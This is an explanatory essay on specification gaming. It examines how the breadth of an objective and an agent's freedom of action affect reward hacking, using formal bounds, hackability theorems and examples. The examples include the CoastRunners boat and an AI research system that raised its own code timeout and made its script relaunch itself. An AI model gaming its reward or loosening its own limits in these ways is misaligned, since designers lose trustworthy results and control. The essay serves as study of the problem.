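# How the breadth of an objective and an agent's freedom of action together affect specification gaming

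## What are specification gaming, objective breadth and action latitude?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective but is not what the objective's designer intended. Students do it when they copy a classmate's homework to get marks without learning the material. Researchers mostly use the term for artificial agents. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and had collected around 60 examples by then. Many authors call it "reward hacking".

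How often specification gaming happens, and how bad the results are, plausibly depends on both the breadth of the objective and the agent's action latitude. Action latitude is how many different outcomes the agent can bring about in its situation.

The most famous case of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats round a course but earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise those points, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

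The other classic case involves a robot hand trained without a written scoring rule. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presents an algorithm that infers a reward function that explains a person's choices. The person watches pairs of video clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the clip in each pair that comes closer to the goal. On a grasping task, the agent moved its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. It did well on the objective, which was a person's opinion of its behaviour, without achieving the goal. To correct this, the team added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

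### States, actions, policies and returns

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where every boat is and which targets are standing. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as steering left. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* calls the set of all valid actions in an environment the "action space". This set is finite in Go and continuous for a robot in the physical world. A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.

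After each action the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and observes the new state. Then it acts again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes most reinforcement-learning algorithms as running on this loop. The *return* is the reward summed over a whole run, often with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, regardless of how the policy earns it. It therefore favours circling a lagoon over winning a race if circling has the higher expected return.

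Specification gaming arises because the reward is usually a substitute for the *true objective*, which is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The measurable objective that the agent is given instead is called the *proxy*. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a recommender system whose engineers want to improve users' well-being but use click-through rates or watch-time because well-being is hard to measure.

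Researchers also use proxies when the real goal is easy to measure but rarely achieved. In the dungeon game NetHack, wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reports that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of heading for the goal.

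Camping and circling the lagoon are *exploits*, particular ways to raise the proxy without serving the true objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable, roughly, when some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true objective.

### Two senses of a broad objective

"Broad" can mean two different things when applied to an objective. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a robot arm whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Leaving out such conditions makes the specification "too broad"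 in the sense that too many outcomes satisfy it. But the fuller specification could also be called broader, because it covers more of what the designers cared about.

Breadth can mean coverage or scope. *Coverage* is how much of the true objective the proxy takes into account. *Scope* is how much of the world, and how long a period, the objective concerns. The extra Lego conditions increase coverage but not scope, since the task still involves two blocks and a short period.

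A household robot shows how far apart the two can be. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, and whose reward is for minimising visible clutter. Such a robot might hide things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. Suppose the reward applies to every room, every day, for a year. The objective then has a wide scope and poor coverage, because visible clutter is only one of the things the owner minds about. Now suppose the owner asks for one mug to go from the table to the sink within five minutes, unbroken, with no drips on the carpet and nothing else knocked over. That objective has a tiny scope, and it covers nearly everything the owner cares about where the mug is concerned. (An objective can also be narrow both ways, like keeping visible clutter off one table until lunch. Wide both ways would mean a full account of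 how the household wants to live, which nobody has written.)

Designers use the discount factor, γ, to help set how far into the future an objective's scope extends. With γ at 0.99, a point of reward that arrives a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. With γ at 0.9, it is worth about 0.00003, so the agent has almost no incentive to pursue rewards that far off.

The two senses aren't fully independent. Pan and colleagues sort misspecified proxies into three types. A proxy can include the right considerations but weight them wrongly, as when a traffic controller's reward counts commute time correctly but gives too little weight to acceleration, and so to carbon emissions. It can use a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. Or it can measure the right thing over too small a domain, which they call scope misspecification.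 In their example, a city monitors speeds only on its highways because monitoring every road costs too much, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. The true objective included those streets, so the proxy's narrower scope also reduces its coverage. The mug instruction avoids this problem only because what the owner wanted for the mug was equally narrow.

A goal with a small scope also doesn't necessarily take little effort. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses "task" to mean a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. Making as many paperclips as possible meets none of these conditions. The enchanted broomstick in Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* only has to fill one cauldron, but its effort can be unlimited even if it has a deadline of 1 p.m. and the job counts as done at 90 percent full. If the broomstick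 maximises the probability that the cauldron is full, that probability never quite reaches 1, because a camera or a memory could be faulty. Each extra bucket raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

### What action latitude consists of

The obvious part of latitude is the list of actions an agent can take. This list differs across the simulated environments in which Pan and colleagues ran experiments. An agent flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid has eighteen actions, while an agent setting pandemic policy has three: tighten social-distancing rules by a stage, loosen them by a stage, or leave them alone.

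An agent with the same controls has more freedom of action when it can set them more precisely. In the traffic simulation, the action is a car's acceleration, which can take any value in a range. The researchers reduced the precision by rounding each value to the nearest multiple of a chosen step. For example, if accelerations run from −3 to 3, rounding to whole numbers leaves 7 options and rounding to tenths leaves 61.

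Action latitude also depends on the number of steps, because even a short list of actions can produce many sequences. The pandemic agent chooses among its three actions once a day. That gives it 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences over ten days and about 206 trillion over thirty, which is too many for anyone to review one by one.

Counting sequences overstates latitude, though, because many sequences lead to the same outcome. The pandemic simulation has only five stages of regulation, so all 59,049 sequences end on one of five stages, although the infections and economic damage along the way can still differ. A better measure of latitude is the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reviews a formal measure close to this. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings.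 In a world without randomness, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

Their standard illustration is an agent in a maze that can move north, east, south or west, or stay put. In five steps it can follow 5⁵ = 3,125 different action sequences, but on an open floor these lead to only 61 different squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits. Ten steps allow nearly 9.8 million sequences but lead to only 221 squares. Walls reduce the number of reachable squares further without changing the list of actions. Latitude therefore depends on both the agent and its surroundings, and can't be determined from the list of actions alone.

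Empowerment is an imperfect measure for this purpose. It counts only effects that the agent can sense, but an exploit could depend on something its sensors don't detect. It also weighs all outcomes equally, although a single bad outcome matters more than many harmless ones.

Tools and permissions are the hardest part of latitude to count, because what a single action such as "edit a file" allows depends on which files the agent can open and what the rest of the system does with them. Dharna and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, a system in which language models propose machine-learning experiments, write the code, run it and write up the results. It worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a two-hour limit on running code, but it had permission to modify the experiment code. When one experiment ran past the limit, the system changed the timeout from two hours to four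 instead of making its code faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script relaunch itself repeatedly until it crashed.

An agent's latitude is what its situation permits it to do, which is different from its skill at finding options within those limits. Pan and colleagues use the term "optimization power" for the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, and they count model size, training time, the action space and the quality of the agent's observations as contributing to it. This is a sensible way to describe a *policy set*, meaning all the policies an agent could end up following, but it combines latitude with skill. Two agents with identical controls can have very different policy sets if one is too small or too briefly trained to discover what the controls allow.

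### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes representing the work of more than 100 researchers, and they divide reward hacking into two broad categories. In the first, the reward itself is flawed, and the agent is rewarded for the wrong thing even though it follows the environment's rules. Researchers usually fix this by changing what earns reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment is too loosely constrained, so the agent bypasses the challenge through a glitch or an omission. The usual fix is to correct the bug or enforce a constraint that everyone had taken for granted.

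They also call the boundary between the categories "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints together specify a task. Krakovna and colleagues similarly use "task specification" to include the choice of training environment as well as the design of the reward.

Two borderline cases show that whether specification gaming is classed as a loose environment or a flawed reward depends at least as much on the repair as on the behaviour. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area originally had no edges, and the hiding team learned to grab a wall and run away with it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Dharna and colleagues file the case under loose environments but admit that it could easily have gone under flawed rewards. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to walk their units out of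 the zone they controlled, where the game's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers changed how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues write that the same behaviour would have counted as hacking the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for the handover.

Even the boat example, which is classed as a flawed reward, is not clear-cut. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle forever if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon. The scoring rule would have been the same, and people might well have continued to think it was a good one.

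A nuclear fusion experiment illustrates the choice between broadening an objective and restricting an agent's actions. Researchers trained an agent to control the magnetic coils that hold plasma in place inside a tokamak, a type of experimental fusion reactor. The agent succeeded, partly by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the team not to do this again. The team removed those coils from the agent's action space and retrained it, and the new agent controlled the plasma without the strain. The objective still did not account for strain, though the team could presumably have added a penalty for it instead of removing the coils.

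If that works in general, then freedom of action matters in its own right, alongside flaws in the objective. To test whether the risk of specification gaming grows with latitude, researchers can keep the proxy unchanged while giving the agent more actions, finer control, more steps or more permissions, and train it on that proxy. They can then judge the result by the true objective, as Pan and colleagues do with their agents.

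## Why can more freedom of action make an imperfect objective worse?

In such an experiment, if an agent always picks the available policy with the highest proxy score, giving it more policies can't lower that score, because every policy it had before is still available. But the policy it picks may do worse on the true objective than its earlier choice did.

Suppose an agent picks the option with the highest proxy score and has two options, each written as (proxy score, true value): (5, 5) and (4, 4). It picks (5, 5). If it gains a third option, (9, 0), it switches to that one, so the proxy score rises from 5 to 9 and the true value falls from 5 to 0. If the third option is (10, 10) instead, both numbers rise to 10. If it is (3, 20), the agent still picks (5, 5), even though the new option has a much higher true value.

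The guarantee about the proxy score assumes that the agent finds the best policy, but a real training run can get stuck in a larger set. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, which gradually shifts probability towards outputs that earn more reward. Some outputs are bad by the true reward but mediocre by the proxy, scoring below the best output but above the untrained policy's average. Training can shift probability towards such an output and stall near it, which delays any improvement in the true reward. A new option can therefore do harm temporarily even if it never has the highest proxy score.

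### A bound on the loss

There is a limit to how much true value a maximising agent can lose. Write P(π) for the proxy score of a policy π and T(π) for its true value, in the same units. Let ε be the largest gap between the two, in either direction, over all the policies in the set. The agent picks π_P, the policy with the highest proxy score. The designer would have preferred π_T, the policy with the highest true value. The loss is the difference in true value between them, which splits into three parts:

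$$T(\pi_T) - T(\pi_P) = [T(\pi_T) - P(\pi_T)] + [P(\pi_T) - P(\pi_P)] + [P(\pi_P) - T(\pi_P)]$$

The first bracket is the amount by which the proxy underrates the best policy, which is at most ε. The middle bracket is zero or negative, because no policy has a higher proxy score than π_P. The last is the amount by which the proxy overrates the agent's pick, again at most ε. Therefore

$$T(\pi_T) - T(\pi_P) \le 2\varepsilon$$

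The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose the options are (5, 10) and (5.1, 0.1), so the two numbers in each pair differ by 5. The agent picks the second option because 5.1 is greater than 5, and loses 10 − 0.1 = 9.9.

Enlarging the policy set can raise ε but never lower it, because ε is the largest gap across all policies in the set. The bound therefore can't fall either, although the actual loss can. With only (5, 5) and (4, 4), the bound and the loss are both zero. Adding (9, 0) raises the bound to 18 and the loss to 5. Adding (10, 10) as well leaves the bound at 18 but returns the loss to zero, because the agent no longer chooses (9, 0). A maximising agent does badly when the proxy ranks a bad option above the best one, which is also the condition for reward hacking in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

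The bound has limited practical use, because a designer who could measure the largest gap over every policy would know the true value of every policy and would hardly need a proxy. But the bound does suggest that the policies most worth removing first are those on which the proxy is most wrong.

### Choosing the best of many options

Drawing the options at random is a fairer test than hand-picking numbers, which can be chosen to make extra options look good or bad. Suppose each option's true value comes from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and its proxy score is the true value plus an independent error from the same distribution. The agent takes the option with the highest proxy score.

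True value and error contribute equally to the spread of proxy scores, so on average half of any given score is true value. The expected true value of the agent's pick is therefore half the expected top score. A University of Washington table lists the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws as 1.54. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that the expected maximum is proportional to the standard deviation. The expected top score is therefore about 2.18, of which 1.09 is true value.

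For 1,000 options, the expected maximum is about 3.24 before the rescaling, according to a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). After the rescaling, the expected true value of the chosen option is about 2.29.

| Number of options | Proxy score of the pick | True value of the pick | Overestimate | Best true value available | Loss |
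|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 0.95 |

Here, having more options improves the agent's pick by the true objective as well as by the proxy. But the amount by which the proxy overestimates the pick grows as fast as the pick's true value, and the loss relative to the best available option roughly doubles between 10 options and 1,000. Anyone who judges the agent by its proxy score will therefore be more disappointed as options are added, even though the results improve.

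*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this disappointment in ordinary decision-making. A person who ranks alternatives by uncertain estimates and takes the top one should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. The errors in the example average zero across all the options, but picking the highest score favours options with positive errors. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In the example, this means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the same option on top.

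The adjustment does change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others, which is plausible when an agent gains actions that the proxy's designers didn't have in mind. Suppose an agent with the ten original options gains 1,000 more whose errors have a standard deviation of 5. The top score now almost always belongs to a new option. It averages about 16.5, but only 1/26 of that, or about 0.64, is true value. The extra freedom has therefore reduced the expected true value from 1.09 to 0.64, even though the errors are normally distributed. An agent that discounted each score according to its reliability would mostly have chosen from the original ten.

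### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are very rarely enormous. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Wealth and financial returns are common examples.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the same model of a proxy as true value plus independent error. It considers only the options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the remaining options also grows without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value returns to the average over all options, so picking from the very highest scores is no better than picking at random.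 The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

How strongly a high score indicates true value depends on the tails of the error distribution. To score at least 10, an option with true value 1 needs an error of at least 9, while an option with true value 0 needs an error of at least 10. If errors are standard normal, the smaller error is about 15,000 times as likely, so the options that reach 10 are overwhelmingly the better ones. If errors have a heavy tail, with the chance of an error above x proportional to 1/x³, the smaller error is only 1.37 times as likely, and at a score of 100 the ratio falls to 1.03. With such heavy-tailed errors, a very high score is evidence of a very large error but almost no evidence of true value.

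*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) describes what happens before that limit is reached. When true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow a power law (a heavy tail like the one above), stricter selection on the proxy first raises the expected true value, then sharply lowers it to what it would be with no selection. With exponentially distributed errors, the expected true value rises and then levels off. With normal errors, the proxy loses its correlation with true value among the top scorers, but extremely slowly. If true value has a thicker tail than the errors, the proxy works best among the very highest scorers.

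They also give a rough rule for how selective to be when errors have thick tails. If the proxy and true value have correlation ρ, keeping a top fraction of candidates smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This threshold is nearly half of the candidates for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, which few real proxies can reach.

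El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user becomes attached to whatever it has already recommended. The proxy underestimates how strong this attachment is. Candidate algorithms differ only in how far they move the next recommendation in response to feedback. Across 100,000 randomly drawn candidates, the proxy had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. The best candidate had a true score of 56,539, but the candidate with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of only 986. They don't consider such a simple model compelling evidence about what happens in practice, but it does show that a proxy can correlate well with the true objective across all candidates and still select a very bad one.

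A single rise and fall seems to be the typical pattern. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, selecting harder on a proxy either moves the true reward steadily in one direction or has exactly one turning point. (There may be exceptions outside those conditions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical computations with log-normal errors have true value rising, falling and rising again, though they caution that the computations may be unreliable.)

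Most of these results assume that errors are independent of true value, which is doubtful for exploits. The CoastRunners boat scored highly because it circled the lagoon, and circling the lagoon was also why it didn't finish the race. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal distributions with mean zero, they find that the expected true value above a high proxy threshold m is approximately

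$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

where a is the variance of true value, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. If true value varies more than the error does, the fraction is always positive, and harder selection keeps helping. The fraction can turn negative, however, if the errors are larger and run against true value. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so every extra point on the proxy costs a quarter of a point of true value. No heavy tails are necessary.

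Dependence between an option's error and its true value can do more harm when the errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mainly on options with low true value, so the expected true value falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which it falls without limit because the worst options have the heaviest error tails, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

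Kwa and colleagues give a neat example in which light tails don't save the proxy. The proxy is exactly right about options whose true value is below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with variance 4 for all the options in between. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the options in between, so their expected true value can't grow past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because a normal error still favours the better options within that range. Their point survives the correction.)

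To find out which kind of error real proxies have, Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models, which score text as a stand-in for human judgement. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked mostly consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that optimising hard against such reward models eventually reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because text that exploits a reward model's errors also tends to be bad. If they are right, models that assume errors are independent of quality are too optimistic about what happens when an agent gains more options.

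### When is a proxy hackable?

A designer might want a guarantee that doesn't depend on probabilities at all. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and three colleagues, asks when such a guarantee is possible. Let J₁ be the expected return under one reward function and J₂ the expected return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a policy set, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

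$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true objective, switching from π to π′ increases the proxy but reduces true value. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the reward functions are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can reduce true value. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when their true values differ, but it can't rank them in the opposite order.

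By this definition, (5, 5) and (4, 4) form an unhackable set, and adding (9, 0) makes it hackable. Adding more policies can never undo this, because the reversed pair stays in the set. Even adding (10, 10), which makes the agent's final choice perfect, leaves the set hackable.

Two kinds of proxy are unhackable but uninteresting. A constant proxy gives every policy the same score, so it provides no guidance. An equivalent proxy ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true objective does. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the policy set contains an open subset, any two reward functions that are unhackable and not constant are equivalent, so no other kind of unhackable proxy exists. Roughly, an open subset contains some policy together with every sufficiently small variation on it. This condition covers a large class of policy sets, including the set of all policies, because an agent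 that picks actions at random can always shift its probabilities slightly.

The reason is that returns are linear in visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action, written F^π(s, a), is the expected number of times that the policy takes that action in that state, with later times counting for less according to the discount factor. The return is each reward multiplied by its visit count, all added up:

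$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

An agent that repeatedly chooses among three actions in a single state shows how the theorem follows from this. The true rewards for actions A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 3, 1 and 0. The proxy looks harmless because it undervalues B but still ranks the three actions correctly. Suppose one policy always chooses B, and another chooses A half the time and C half the time. The mixed policy has a higher average proxy reward than always choosing B (1.5 versus 1) but a lower average true reward (1.5 versus 2), so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

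Here the visit counts are the shares of A, B and C, so every policy is a point in a triangle with corners A, B and C. Because returns are linear, policies with equal true value lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal proxy score. The policies with the same true value as B lie on the line from corner B to the mixture of two-thirds A and one-third C. Those with the same proxy score as B lie on the line from corner B to the mixture of one-third A and two-thirds C. Every policy between these two lines has a higher proxy score than B but a lower true value. This region disappears only if the two lines coincide, in which case the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

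The general proof uses the same argument in more dimensions. Skalse and colleagues show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts, so the visit counts of some policy can change slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If the surfaces of equal proxy score and equal true value through that policy differ, a small step into the region between them gives a pair of policies that the two reward functions rank in opposite orders. If the surfaces coincide, the corresponding surfaces through every other policy also coincide because both values are linear in the visit counts, and the reward functions are equivalent over the whole set.

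The problem remains even if we exclude strange policies that no competent agent would end up following. Corollary 2 shows this for two sets of policies. The first contains all policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. The second contains all nearly deterministic policies, which in every state choose one action with at least some fixed probability below 1. Theorem 1 applies to both sets because each contains an open subset.

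The three-action example also has reversed pairs of this kind. Suppose one policy chooses A 97 percent of the time and C 3 percent, while another chooses A 95 percent and B 5 percent. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (2.91 versus 2.90) but lower on the true objective (2.91 versus 2.95). Both policies are nearly deterministic and come within 0.1 of the best possible return on either measure.

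So shrinking an agent's policy set doesn't remove hackability if the agent can still vary its behaviour a little in every direction. Removing the differences over which the two objectives disagree does help. If the agent above loses action C, the proxy and the true return both rise with the share of A, so they can't conflict. The result is this simple only because one state and two actions leave a single share to vary. An agent with many states will usually still be able to vary its behaviour in many directions after losing an action, and Theorem 1 then applies to the remaining policies.

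### Finite policy sets and world models

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, because it relies on making small changes to a policy. An agent restricted to deterministic policies in a finite environment has only finitely many to choose from. In the three-action example, these are always A, always B and always C, and the proxy that had seemed harmless is in fact harmless when the agent can choose only among them. A cruder proxy that gives a reward of 3 for A and 0 for B or C is also harmless, because it ranks B and C equally but doesn't reverse the true order of any two policies.

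Theorem 2 of the same paper generalises this to any true reward function and any suitable finite set of policies. There is always a proxy that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward function. The proof gradually changes the true reward function into its exact opposite. Along the way, some pair of policies must switch order, and the two tie just before they switch. The reward function at the first tie is the required proxy.

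The original theorem required only two or more policies with different visit counts, which is too weak a condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) adds the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. For example, suppose there are just two policies and the true objective ranks the first higher. A proxy can only rank the first higher too, which makes it equivalent, rank the second higher, which makes the pair hackable, or tie them, which makes it constant. The same is true of any number of policies on one line, because a single number then determines the whole ranking, and two policies with different visit counts can tie only if all the policies tie. The gap in the original theorem is minor, since few realistic policy sets lie on one line.

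Theorem 2 proves that a safe proxy exists, but the construction starts from the true reward function, which the designer can't write down. The theorem gives no reason to think that a proxy the designer already has is safe. There may also be few differences between policies that a proxy can safely leave out. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. A proxy could give two of the four policies equal value and still keep the order of the others, but giving three equal value always produced a constant reward.

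*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is mainly about errors in the world models that some agents use to plan. A world model is a learned approximation of how actions change the world. Even if the reward is perfect, an agent can find a plan that does well in the model and badly in reality. The paper calls two world models exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the first policy does better under one model and the second does better under the other. This matches the definition of hackability for two reward functions. On any policy set with an open subset, every two world models are exploitable unless they are equivalent or all policies are equally good under one of them. The proof needs new methods because returns are linear in rewards but not in the probabilities of moving from state to state.

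Theorem 2, however, has no counterpart for world models on finite policy sets. The counterexample has two states, two actions and a starting state chosen by a fair coin. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The policy set contains one policy that always takes the rewarded action, one that never does, and one that does so in only one of the two states. However the states follow one another, the first policy earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third earns an amount in between. The three rank in the same order under every possible world model, so there is no unexploitable model that isn't equivalent.

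This negative result is weaker than it sounds. The guarantee fails in the counterexample because all the models agree, so none of them could mislead the agent about these three policies. The result shows that the reassuring theorem for rewards doesn't carry over, but it doesn't show that planning from a short list of policies is dangerous. The paper leaves open whether some simple condition would guarantee a safe imperfect model on a finite list.

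### Does hackable mean hacked?

One objection to all these theorems is that their definition of hackability is too strict. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the agent would never encounter that pair and the difference is as small as 2.91 against 2.95. Nearly every useful proxy counts as hackable under this definition, so it does little to separate dangerous proxies from good ones.

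Skalse and colleagues largely accept this. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They are particularly uneasy about its symmetry. It counts policies with a low proxy score and high true value as well as the reverse, although an agent is unlikely to stumble on the first kind while pursuing the proxy. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. (Simple policies of this kind can still matter. An agent may pass through one early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon it as the proxy score climbs.)

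Ignoring small reversals makes guarantees possible again. Suppose that the proxy is never wrong by more than ε about any policy. A reversed pair consists of a policy that the proxy overrates relative to another, and the two errors together can't exceed 2ε. So the proxy and the true objective can't disagree by more than ε each about which of two policies is better. This adds two gaps in the same way as the loss bound did, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same step for world models. There the largest possible gap is

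$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}$$

where rewards lie between 0 and 1, h is the effective planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), and δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for a single step. If δ is 0.001 and h is 10, the gap is at most about 0.09 out of a maximum return of 10. If h is 100, it is at most about 9 out of 100. The same small error in the model can therefore cause reversals that are ten times as large relative to the maximum return. The guarantee covers every policy set, so it holds however much latitude the agent has, but only for an agent that doesn't look too far ahead.

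Another approach is to compare the result with a standard that people already find acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition of this kind by Laidlaw and colleagues. It covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before training. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is (4, 4), and the agent moves from (5, 5) to a new option, (9, 4.5). The set is now hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition, but the move isn't hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the agent's true return of 4.5 is still higher than the reference policy's 4. An agent that moved to (9, 0) would fail by both standards.

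The reason for the strict definition is that nobody can reliably predict which policies a training run will visit, and better optimisation sometimes changes behaviour suddenly. Skalse and colleagues cite an agent controlling Half-Cheetah, a simulated running creature, which learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. The policies that earlier, less capable agents found are therefore weak evidence that a new agent probably won't find a bad one. Unhackability would make such evidence unnecessary, but it is nearly impossible to achieve, so this guarantee is rarely available.

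The theorems prove that reversals exist, but how often agents find them is an empirical question. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards, optimising the proxy often improves the true return at first and then reduces it. A designer who gives an agent more freedom and sees better results may therefore still see the true return fall as optimisation continues.

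## Is a narrow objective safer than a broad one?

Unhackable proxies are so rare that a designer usually has to accept a flawed one and decide how broad to make it. Reducing its coverage creates more omissions for the agent to exploit, but a smaller scope gives the agent fewer reasons to interfere with whatever the designer left out.

### When a proxy leaves something out

Omissions from an objective do the most damage when the things a person cares about compete for the same resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, and the person wants more of each. Resources are finite, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent keeps increasing a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

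The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. Suppose these two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero.

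| Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Improving the proxy raises true utility until all four attributes reach 5. After that, improving it lowers true utility, and the last 1 percent of improvement in the proxy reduces true utility by 1.86 points.

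The loss stops there only because diversity and well-being can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can fall below any level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. The result holds for any proxy that increases with the attributes it includes, so it applies even to a proxy that includes 99 out of 100 attributes.

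Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Take two attributes, x and y, whose sum can't exceed 0, and let true utility be

$$U = -2^{-x} - 2^{-y}$$

If the proxy is x alone, raising x from 0 to 10 forces y down to −10, and true utility falls from −2 to about −1,024. Each further point of x roughly doubles the loss. If y can't fall below −3, the agent has to stop at x = 3, where true utility is about −8. So limiting how far the agent can lower y also limits the harm, even though the proxy still leaves out y. If true utility were x + y, the agent could keep raising x and lowering y without reducing true utility.

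### When a proxy includes everything

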